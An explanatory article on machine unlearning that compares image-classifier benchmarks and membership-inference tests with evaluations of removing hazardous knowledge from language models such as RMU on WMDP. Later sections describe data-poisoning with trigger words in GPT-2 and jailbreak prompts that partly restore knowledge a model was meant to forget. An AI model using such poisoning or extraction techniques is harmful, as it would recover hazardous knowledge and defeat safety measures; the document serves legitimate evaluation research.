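# What image-classifier unlearning benchmarks teach about removing hazardous knowledge from language models

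## What does it mean to make an image classifier or a language model forget?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget part of what it learned without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. Much of the later interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their data, and a company that has trained a model on those data has to work out what deletion means for the model. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists other kinds of data that a model might need to forget, including outdated examples, wrong labels, data planted by an attacker and data that carry harmful biases.

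According to the literature review in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), early work on unlearning in neural networks dealt mainly with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to language models, often to remove knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. By then, work on image classifiers had shown that weak tests overstated how much a model had forgotten, that simple methods were hard to beat, and that models often kept information in their weights that no longer showed in their outputs. How far these findings hold for hazardous knowledge is a separate question.

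### Deleting people from an age predictor

Suppose a company trains a network to guess a person's age group from a photograph of the face, and some of the people in the training data later ask it to delete them. The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, built this case. They took CASIA-SURF, a collection of face images, with each image labelled as one of ten age groups, and trained a ResNet-18 (a small, standard image network) on it for 30 passes. The finished model labelled 98.98% of its training images correctly and 96.43% of the test images, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*

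The *forget set* is the training data that the model should forget. Here it consists of the images of the people who want to leave, about 2% of the training images. The *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The organisers put all of a person's images in the same set. This matters because a model that drops one photograph of someone but still trains on three others has hardly forgotten that person. Other researchers choose the forget set differently. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, used a random 10% of the training images, and Kurmanji and colleagues removed every training image of one category in some experiments.

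The *retrained model* is what the company would get by training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Nothing in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can come from the deleted images, so researchers use it as the reference for perfect forgetting. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) still calls it the "gold standard".

A model that has perfectly forgotten a set of faces can still classify most of their ages correctly. In the competition, the retrained model got 85.6% of the forget set right because it had learned about ages from other people. If a model did much worse than that on a few particular faces, the unusual errors could reveal who had asked for deletion. An outsider could look for such traces with a *membership inference test*, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data.

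Retraining is one form of *exact unlearning*. Another splits the training data into parts and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models trained on the deleted data. This saves no computation when the requests affect every part, and developers have to adopt the scheme before training. *Approximate unlearning* changes the trained model's weights to make it resemble the retrained model. It takes less computation and works on existing models, but the resemblance isn't guaranteed.

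"Resembles" needs a definition, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the images vary from run to run, so there is a whole spread of possible retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compare two probability distributions. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

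$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Exact unlearning has $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.7$, no outcome is more than about twice as likely under one procedure as under the other. For most approximate methods nobody can derive these two numbers from theory, so researchers have to estimate them by experiment, and the estimate is only as good as the experiment.

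Not everyone accepts the retrained model as the standard for forgetting. Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching the retrained model's weights doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything. Retraining with slightly different settings also gives a different model, so a method can succeed without matching one particular retrained model. Their own view is that forgetting depends on the purpose. Someone removing a harmful bias wants the highest possible error on the forget set, while someone protecting privacy wants an error only as high as the retrained model's. Hazardous knowledge looks closer to the bias case, because few people would mind if a model were conspicuously ignorant about weapons.

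### What a method has to achieve, and the methods that recur

An unlearning method has to bring the model close to the retrained one, keep its accuracy on the retain set and on new images, and take much less time than retraining. The NeurIPS competition cut off any method that took longer than roughly 20% of the retraining time. It also multiplied each method's forgetting score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, once for the retain set and once for the test set. A method that forgot well by wrecking the model therefore lost most of its points. Cadet and colleagues measure speed as the retraining time divided by the method's own running time, so a value below 1 means that retraining would have been faster.

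The aims conflict. Retraining meets the first two but not the third. Overwriting the weights with random numbers is fast and erases every face, but it also erases everything else the model learned.

Most unlearning methods adapt the steps of ordinary training. Training computes a *loss*, a measure of the model's error on some examples, and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many times makes the model accurate.

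The *fine-tuning baseline* continues training the model on the retain set alone, in the hope that it will forget what it learned from the forget set. This relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose earlier material as it trains on other material.

*Gradient ascent* reverses the direction of training on the forget set, so each step raises the model's error on that data, but the procedure does nothing to protect what else the model has learned.

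*Gradient difference*, which vision papers call NegGrad+ or NG+, adds that protection by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In effect, it minimises the retain loss minus some multiple of the forget loss, and whoever runs it has to choose the multiple.

*Random relabelling* gives each forget image a random label and trains the model on those labels. In the age predictor, a child's photograph in the forget set might be labelled as a pensioner's. The version in *Deep Unlearn* draws new labels on every pass and trains on the retain set at the same time.

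*SCRUB*, which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed, uses two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that is trained further. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set, with an ordinary training loss on the retain set added. The two goals interfered with each other and made the loss oscillate, so the method alternates between passes over the forget set and passes over the retain set, then finishes with extra retain passes to repair damage. For privacy uses, it then rewinds to the saved version of the model whose forget-set error is closest to the final model's error on comparable images that were never in the training data.

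Triantafillou and colleagues noticed that most competition entries had an "erase" phase, which tries to remove the influence of the forget set, and a "repair" phase, which restores the model's accuracy. The phases overlap, since fine-tuning on the retain set does a little of both, but the distinction is useful for understanding a new method. The older methods are also still in use. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025) lists fine-tuning, random relabelling and gradient ascent as the three widely adopted baselines, and *RULER* (2026), a paper on checking unlearning through a model's internal representations, runs its experiments on gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB.

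### From deleted faces to hazardous knowledge

A language model picks up facts and skills by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Unlike the age predictor, it usually can't be compared with a retrained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that full retraining is generally infeasible because of the amount of training data, and that outside auditors usually cannot get the data at all. The survey restates the goal without the retrained model, saying that the unlearned model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content. This goal is less precise. The right accuracy for the age predictor on the forget set could be computed, and it was 85.6%, but there is no equivalent figure for a language model's knowledge of virology.

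Researchers use two tests instead. The test for hazardous knowledge is usually WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and the published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, and a few early results refer to that version. A model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it gives the highest probability, and random guessing scores 25%.

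The benchmark is called a "proxy" because it measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind, on the assumption that a model that has lost this knowledge will also have lost the dangerous knowledge. A public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues asked experts to flag sensitive questions and removed them. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. The team tested the assumption with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the assumption, though it comes from one model and one subject.

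Low WMDP accuracy alone proves very little, because a model that produces only gibberish would also score about 25%. Researchers therefore also use MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's other abilities. *ICCU* (2026), a more recent unlearning paper, uses MMLU in the same way. If WMDP accuracy falls towards chance while MMLU accuracy stays the same, researchers usually conclude that the model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept the rest. In the original experiments, the unlearning method RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU.

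However, the overall MMLU score averages 57 subjects, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. If the subjects counted equally, one could fall by 28 points and lower the average by only half a point. Unlearning is most likely to harm legitimate subjects closely related to the hazardous material, such as virology and computer security, and the overall score is a poor measure of that damage.

### How RMU works

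Li and colleagues published the method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside WMDP. Unlike the five methods above, which work on the model's outputs, RMU works on its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

Before training starts, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Write $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ for the activations of the model under training at one chosen layer on token $t$, and $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ for those of the frozen copy. The forget loss, averaged over the tokens of the forget text, is

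$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{mean}_{\,t\, \in\, \text{forget text}} \; \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Lowering this loss drives the activations on hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text was about. The retain loss is

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{mean}_{\,t\, \in\, \text{retain text}} \; \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

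which holds the activations on harmless text near their original values. RMU minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. For Zephyr-7B the team set $c$ to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200, applied the loss at layer 7 and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

RMU is similar in structure to gradient difference, with one term that damages what the model should forget and one that protects the rest. But gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a model's error on a text can keep growing, whereas RMU's forget loss reaches its minimum of zero once the activations reach the target $c\,u$.

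The team's experiments suggest that this lowers test scores because later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. The direction of the activations seems to matter less. The first version of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but further experiments showed that the gain came from making the activations larger. A random direction worked equally well, so RMU uses one.

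The forget text is a stand-in for the hazardous part of the original training data, which nobody outside the developer could pick out. For biology, the team used the research papers from which they had written the WMDP questions, and for cybersecurity they used passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept the questions out of training because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples of it. Deciding which texts belong in such a set is harder than listing the people who asked to have their data removed from an age predictor. The retain text was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because retain text closer to the hazardous subjects tended to teach the model the forgotten material again. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

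### Two explanations of a low score

Because RMU changes only three layers, Li and colleagues wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The same doubt applies to any model that fails WMDP after unlearning. The cause may be *suppression*, where the model no longer shows the information but its weights still hold it, or *removal*, where the weights no longer hold the information and recovering it is as hard as learning it from scratch. Either would put the model's score near 25%. The difference matters most when other people can change the weights, as anyone can once the developer has published them.

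*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives an exact condition for removal. Consider the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine the same model trained in a world where it was 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ between the two worlds in any predictable way. The condition is $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. A model that has only learned to decline the question fails this condition if its weights still depend on the true date.

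Nobody can train a large model both with and without the data to be forgotten and compare the results, so researchers try to recover the information instead. A common method is the *relearning test*, which briefly trains the unlearned model further to see whether the forgotten material returns. Researchers usually take quick recovery as a sign that the information was suppressed rather than removed, but it can also happen when the information is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model contains none of the information, yet a single training step restores the performance. The training data supply the missing information, and the model is in a state that lets it learn that information immediately. Removing information therefore does not guarantee *tamper resistance*, which is how well unlearning survives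 later changes to the weights. Such a guarantee also has to cover how the model behaves under the further training that an attacker would use.

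## How did weak tests overstate forgetting in image classifiers?

Researchers who work on image classifiers can usually retrain the model without the deleted images, so they can check directly whether an unlearned model behaves like the retrained one. The formal definition of unlearning covers every possible difference between the two models, but most early papers checked only one or two. A model can pass the tests they used even though an outsider could still work out which images the developer deleted.

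### Accuracy on the forget set

The simplest test measures the *accuracy gap*, which is the difference between the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and the retrained model's. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this as arguably the most common measure of forgetting in the literature. An unlearned age predictor would have a gap of zero if it matched the retrained model's accuracy of 85.6%.

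It is easy to bring the accuracy gap with the retrained model to zero without forgetting anything. For example, a retrained model might get 856 of the 1,000 faces in a forget set right, with most of its 144 mistakes on unusual faces. Someone could then damage the original model, which gets nearly all 1,000 right, until it mislabels 144 faces at random. The accuracies would match exactly, but the damaged model would still get most of the unusual faces right, which it could hardly do without having trained on them.

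Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 60% scores the same as one that gives it 99.9%, even though very high confidence is a common sign that an image was in the training data.

### One rule for every image

Membership inference tests do use confidence. In the version that Kurmanji and colleagues used as a baseline, the tester records the unlearned model's loss on half of the forget set and on an equal number of images that the model never trained on, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by loss. The tester then tries the classifier on the other half of the forget set and on other unseen images. If it is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the researchers conclude that the model has forgotten.

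Other papers set a cut-off on the model's confidence, or trained the classifier on retained and unseen images and counted how many forget images it labelled as unseen. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls all of these "population" tests because the tester applies the same rule to every image.

Some images are much harder to classify than others. Suppose that retrained models give the correct label a probability of about 97% on a clear portrait of a dog, while unlearned models give it 99.5%. On a blurred photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa, retrained models give 20% and unlearned models give 60%. Someone who knew these typical values could tell whether a model had once trained on either photograph. But no single cut-off works for both. A cut-off at 40% classes the portrait as a training image under either model, and a cut-off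 at 98% classes the blurred photograph as unseen under either model. A rule fitted to hundreds of such images can therefore do little better than guessing, even when retrained and unlearned models differ clearly on every image.

### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues built U-LiRA, a test with a separate rule for each image. It adapts the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), an existing membership inference test for ordinary models. The tester trains many *shadow models*, stand-ins for the model under test, to learn what that model's output on a given image would look like with and without forgetting.

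To test one image, the tester draws a random training set that includes it, trains a model on that set, and applies the unlearning method to the image. The tester also trains a model on the same set without the image. Repeating this with many training sets gives one group of models that learned the image and then unlearned it, and another of models that were never trained on it.

Next, the tester records the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the image's correct label and rescales it as $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that the results look more like a bell curve, or Gaussian. The tester then fits a Gaussian to each group, with mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$ for the unlearned models and mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$ for the retrained models.

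Finally, the tester computes the same rescaled value, $o$, on the model under test and compares how likely it is under the two curves. The estimated probability that the model once trained on the image is

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_r, \sigma_r^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the curve at $o$. Above one half, the tester concludes that the image was in the training data.

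For example, suppose the unlearned models have a mean of 2.0 and the retrained models a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 83%, then $o$ is about 1.6, which is much closer to the unlearned mean, and $p_{\text{member}}$ is about 0.89. With perfect unlearning, the two curves would coincide and $p_{\text{member}}$ would be one half for every image.

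U-LiRA uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The lemma implies that no other test with the same false-alarm rate could detect more of the forgotten images if the tester knew both distributions exactly. U-LiRA only approximates this ideal, since it reduces each model to one number per image and assumes those numbers follow bell curves.

U-LiRA also requires a tester who knows the training procedure and the unlearning method and can train hundreds of models on similar data, and few outsiders meet all of these conditions. Hayes and colleagues defend this by arguing that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so a test of it should come as close as possible to the strongest attacker. For example, a company can't promise someone that their photograph is gone just because a weak attack failed to find it.

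### What changed under the stronger test

The team tried both kinds of test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They applied each unlearning method to every model 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from a single category. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half served as shadow models, and the other half were tested. For each of the 5,000 images in the category, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.

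U-LiRA was compared with the strongest one-rule test tried, which came from Kurmanji and colleagues. That test had an advantage over U-LiRA because the tester fits its rule to outputs of the model under test.

Before unlearning, the one-rule test and U-LiRA did about equally well, each identifying membership correctly more than 78% of the time. The one-rule test's accuracy fell below 55% after unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and a sparsity method that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Guessing would score 50%, so both methods seemed close to perfect forgetting. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger, so where the one-rule test scored 55%, U-LiRA would score roughly 60% to 65%.

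The methods did remove something, since both tests had scored above 78% before unlearning, but much less than the common test suggested. The tests diverged only after unlearning. Most unlearning methods target an average. SCRUB, for instance, stops based on its error on the forget set as a whole. A one-rule test also depends on the set as a whole, so it is weakest against the kind of model these methods produce.

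The absolute numbers should be treated with some caution because the models overfit badly, and such models tend to leak more about their training data. They reached only 73% accuracy on new images because the team trained them on half the data and without data augmentation (random changes to the images that make memorising harder). The overfitting matters less for the comparison between the tests, since the team ran both on the same models. The team also found a large difference between the tests in a smaller experiment on a language model.

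U-LiRA also showed that the methods worked unevenly across images. For each image, the team compared the estimated membership probability before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the forget set, but every method raised it for some images. Results for the same image also varied with the order in which the models processed the data. The team took one image that U-LiRA usually identified easily and built 100 models that had unlearned it, differing only in that order. U-LiRA classified ten of them as never having trained on the image. How well deletion protects a person who requests it might therefore depend on how the company's computer shuffled the images.

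U-LiRA can also overstate forgetting. For one CIFAR-10 image whose shadow results formed a lopsided, long-tailed distribution, the version that fits a Gaussian curve was right 50.1% of the time, which looks like perfect forgetting. A more flexible curve raised this to 55.6%. In an artificial case with two peaks, the same change raised accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80%. A low U-LiRA score may therefore only mean that the tester used the wrong curve, though a high score is still good evidence that a trace remains.

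### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The organisers of the 2023 competition, who included some of the researchers behind U-LiRA, also tested each image separately to estimate $\varepsilon$, the formal definition's limit on how far unlearned and retrained models can differ. Any rule for telling unlearned models from retrained ones gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, because the models must differ at least enough for the rule to work as well as it does.

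For each face in the forget set, the test compared the rescaled confidence of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models, using many rules to separate the two groups. Some rules used one cut-off, while others used two and assigned everything between them to whichever group was more tightly clustered. The second cut-off helps when an unlearning method produces confidences in a narrow band in the middle of the retrained models' wider range. The averages then match and no single cut-off separates the groups well, although their distributions have clearly different shapes.

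Every rule makes two kinds of mistake. Here the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule takes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The estimate is

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\},$$

with natural logarithms and a small fixed $\delta$. The organisers kept the largest $\hat{\varepsilon}$ that any rule produced, since a method has to withstand the best attack and not just a typical one.

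Suppose $\delta$ is zero. If both error rates are 50%, the rule does no better than chance, and $\hat{\varepsilon} = \log 1 = 0$. If both are 45%, $\hat{\varepsilon} = \log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. If both are 35%, $\hat{\varepsilon} = \log(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62.

The estimate can also be large when the rule's overall accuracy is low. Suppose a rule recognises only 10% of unlearned models but mislabels only 1% of retrained ones. Its overall accuracy is only 54.5%, but when it labels a model as unlearned, it is very probably right, because it gives that label to unlearned models ten times as often as to retrained ones. The formula gives an estimate of $\log(0.10/0.01)$, or about 2.3. Such a rule would be useful to an attacker who only wants to be certain about a few people.

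The organisers then converted each image's $\hat{\varepsilon}$ into points and averaged the points over the forget set. The points halved at each 0.5 step in $\hat{\varepsilon}$, so in the invented example an image at 0.62 would earn half as much as an image at 0.20. The organisers had considered scoring each method by its worst image alone, but many methods looked equally bad by that standard. Some faces had an $\hat{\varepsilon}$ close to the highest measurable value, roughly 6, under all twelve of the methods they later compared. At that level, some outcome is about 400 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

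During the competition, the organisers kept the cut-off rules secret so that participants couldn't design methods around them. The bigger practical problem is how much computation the evaluation takes. The most careful version of the later analysis used 1,024 fresh models of each kind and repeated the whole estimate 20 times. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a method would have no purpose if a company had to spend far more computation on checking it than on retraining. They suggest testing a method once and then reusing it, but this is safe only if its performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new data.

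### Could the cheap tests at least rank the methods?

Even if a cheap test overstates forgetting, it might still show which of two methods forgets more. The evidence on this is mixed.

Among methods that roughly matched the retrained model's accuracy, the accuracy gap gave little indication of which had forgotten more. Several methods in the competition analysis had similar gaps but very different forgetting scores. The gap could still reveal an obvious failure. The fine-tuning baseline got 93.6% of the forget set right, 8 points more than the retrained model, and it also had the lowest forgetting score.

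The one-rule membership test did better in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, ranking the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. They concluded that a test that takes less computation may be enough to compare two methods. When Triantafillou and colleagues tried a test of this kind on the leading competition entries, it seemed to rank them differently than their own score did, but the confidence intervals were too wide for them to draw a firm conclusion.

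These results are compatible because Hayes and colleagues compared methods of very different quality, including one that hardly reduced the exposure of most of the images to be forgotten, while the competition analysis compared entries that had already beaten most of their rivals. A crude test can separate good methods from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly. If so, an early paper's claim that its method beat a weak alternative may well hold up, but its claim that the model had forgotten needs a new test.

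### Averages still hide the most memorised images

*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem within U-LiRA results. It used U-LiRA to test six unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and reported the results separately for the 1% of forgotten images that the model had memorised most strongly. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test gives a random forgotten image a higher membership score than a random unseen one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

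For SCRUB, the AUC was 0.54 over the whole forget set but 0.71 for the most memorised images. The gap was larger for SalUn, a form of random relabelling that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Its AUC was 0.57 over the whole set and 0.91 for the most memorised images. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen images, the test identified 6% of SalUn's whole forget set and 32% of the most memorised images. A per-image test can therefore still mislead if researchers report only its average, which understates the risk to people whose images were most memorised.

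One method, SRF-ON, did well even on the memorised images, with an AUC of 0.52 under U-LiRA, which uses only the model's outputs. The AUC rose to 0.67 when Maheri and colleagues gave the tester the model's weights from before and after unlearning. Few outsiders would have both sets of weights, so this is a demanding standard for a company that keeps its model private, though it is more realistic for a model whose weights are public.

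### Deleting some people can expose others

Most tests of unlearning cover only the forget set, but privacy also matters for people whose data remains in the training set. When Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on retained images, they found that gradient difference had made nearly 70% of them easier to identify as training data. SCRUB and the sparsity method did the same to more than half. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, which increases memorisation.

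Retraining from scratch doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed this for ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Its experiment used the LiRA attack to find the 5,000 training images that were easiest to identify, removed them and trained new models on the other 45,000. The attack's success rate fell by only about half. It would have fallen by a factor of about 15 if the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, but images that had been safe were now the unusual ones. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the result depends on which images are removed. Carlini and colleagues note that the people most at risk may also be the most likely to ask for deletion.

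Later studies found increased exposure under a wider range of methods. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) applied a one-rule membership test to retained images before and after unlearning, using five methods, including full retraining, on three image datasets. The share of retained images that the test correctly identified as training data rose in all fifteen cases. With retraining on CIFAR-10, it rose from about 80% to over 90%. These figures count only correct identifications, so they would also rise if the test had become more likely to label any image as training data, which would produce more false alarms too.

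Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, accounted for false alarms by testing equal numbers of retained and unseen images. They asked what someone could learn by querying the model before and after a deletion, as a user might do to check that a request had worked. On CIFAR-10, with retraining as the unlearning method, a test using only the original ResNet-18 model was right 84% of the time, and one using only the retrained model was right 86% of the time. Using both models raised this to 94%, because a model's confidence tends to change less on images it has memorised than on images it has never seen, so the size of the change helps identify the retained images.

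In that experiment, retraining without 5% of the data lowered accuracy on new images from 81% to 67%, a surprisingly large drop that would exaggerate the shift on unseen images. But the result doesn't depend on that drop. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, retraining barely changed the model's accuracy, and the test was still right 82% of the time with both models, compared with 70% with either one alone. The attack was generally weaker against approximate unlearning, which disturbs the model's predictions on retained images more than retraining does.

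## Do tests of language model unlearning repeat the mistake?

A second test often contradicts reports that a language model has forgotten something, much as it did for image classifiers. Testers can sometimes show this without changing the model's weights, by rewording a question, reading the probabilities behind an answer or looking at the activations. In two cases, researchers ran the same test on an image classifier and a language model, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

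### Planted examples in PaLM 2

U-LiRA needs many models that never trained on the material in question, and training a large language model from scratch that many times is too expensive. Hayes and colleagues instead added the material during *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on a small dataset, so they only had to repeat that step.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2 S, a Google language model from 2023, on 1,000 prompts with high-quality responses plus 300 planted examples. A hundred of these were random strings of letters and digits. Another hundred were questions about private matters, such as someone's salary, with answers that revealed the information. The rest paired harmless questions with false or hostile answers, such as the claim that the Moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. After 15 passes, the model could reproduce the planted responses. The team then tried to remove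 one group at a time with either gradient ascent or the fine-tuning baseline, and tested the models after each of ten passes.

U-LiRA's accuracy on the private facts and the false answers stayed at roughly 80% or higher throughout. The one-rule test was much less accurate, so a tester who relied on it could have concluded that the model had forgotten those facts and answers.

The results for the random strings were different. After two passes of the fine-tuning baseline, the unlearned models' losses on the strings were close to those of models that had never seen them, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. By the tenth pass, its accuracy was as high as before unlearning, because the unlearned models now gave the strings a lower probability than models that had never seen them would. Unusually bad guesses by the age predictor could likewise reveal which examples it had unlearned.

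The team tried to stop unlearning each string at the right moment, by dropping it once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never trained on it. Many strings kept losing probability anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to any random string. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

The experiment was small, with ten shadow models of each kind compared with 128 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The ten of each kind had also trained on identical data in different orders, which makes them more alike and the tester's job easier. The bigger limitation is that the model had memorised every planted example word for word, whereas a model learns virology from a great many documents, none of which matters much on its own.

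### A signal hidden in the training data

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided shadow models by marking some training examples in advance with a signal only they knew. This is a mild form of *data poisoning*, in which someone alters part of the training data to influence the model.

The signal is random noise $\xi$, too faint to see in an image, which the tester adds to the numbers that represent an example and keeps on record. Training on the noisy example leaves a slight imprint of the noise in the model. To look for it after unlearning, the tester takes the clean version of the example and computes the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's loss fastest. The test statistic is

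$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon_p \lVert g \rVert},$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. It measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise. For fresh noise that the model never encountered, $I$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For noise from the training data, the mean is above 0. The tester picks the cut-off that only 1% of fresh noise exceeds and counts how much of the recorded noise exceeds it. With perfect unlearning, that would also be 1%. If the mean had moved to 0.3, it would be about 2%, so the test picks up quite faint traces.

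The team tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. In each case, 1.5% of the training examples carried noise. They tested eight unlearning methods, including the fine-tuning baseline, gradient ascent, gradient difference and SCRUB, giving each the complete list of noisy examples as the forget set and up to 10% of the original training computation. Most of the methods seemed to have worked when judged by a standard one-rule membership test, but the noise test showed that none fully removed the signal from either model.

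Pawelczyk and colleagues also used poisons that do harm. One kind makes an image classifier mislabel a particular picture, and a similar kind makes GPT-2 give the wrong label to reviews that contain a trigger word. No method undid these attacks as well as retraining did. Another kind lowers the image classifier's accuracy on all images. With 2.5% of the training images poisoned, accuracy on new images was about 70%. The fine-tuning baseline raised it to 86.7%, close to the retrained model's 89.2%. The same baseline typically failed against the targeted poisons and the noise, even when the model's general accuracy was good. Good accuracy on new images therefore gives little indication of what a model has forgotten.

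The lesson about weak tests carried over from images to language better than the ranking of methods did. Gradient ascent weakened the noise signal and the targeted poison in the ResNet-18 but not in GPT-2. A noisy version of the fine-tuning baseline weakened the noise signal in GPT-2, but accuracy dropped by 10%. So it would be risky to choose a method for a language model because it did well on images.

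To explain why more training on clean data fails to remove a poison, the team studied simple linear models, where they could calculate exactly how the model would have to change. The change that would undo the poison was nearly at right angles to the direction in which clean examples pushed the model, so further training on the retain set moves the model without moving it towards the retrained one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from much simpler models than GPT-2. In part of this study, GPT-2 was also only classifying reviews into two groups, so the comparison is better evidence about text and images than about stored knowledge.

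### Forgetting one form of a question

Someone worried about hazardous knowledge mostly cares whether a user can still get it out of the model, not whether the model once trained on a certain document. Whether the user succeeds can depend on how they ask.

An early example is a model called "Who's Harry Potter". Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made it in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on text in which generic terms replaced those specific to Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 grade the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages for familiarity with the books. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

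Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this model more widely and found that some of the forgetting persisted. Its familiarity score stayed below the original model's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, though the original model was itself poor in those languages. Using jailbreak prompts or supplying the opening lines of the first book raised the unlearned model's score, but not to the original model's level.

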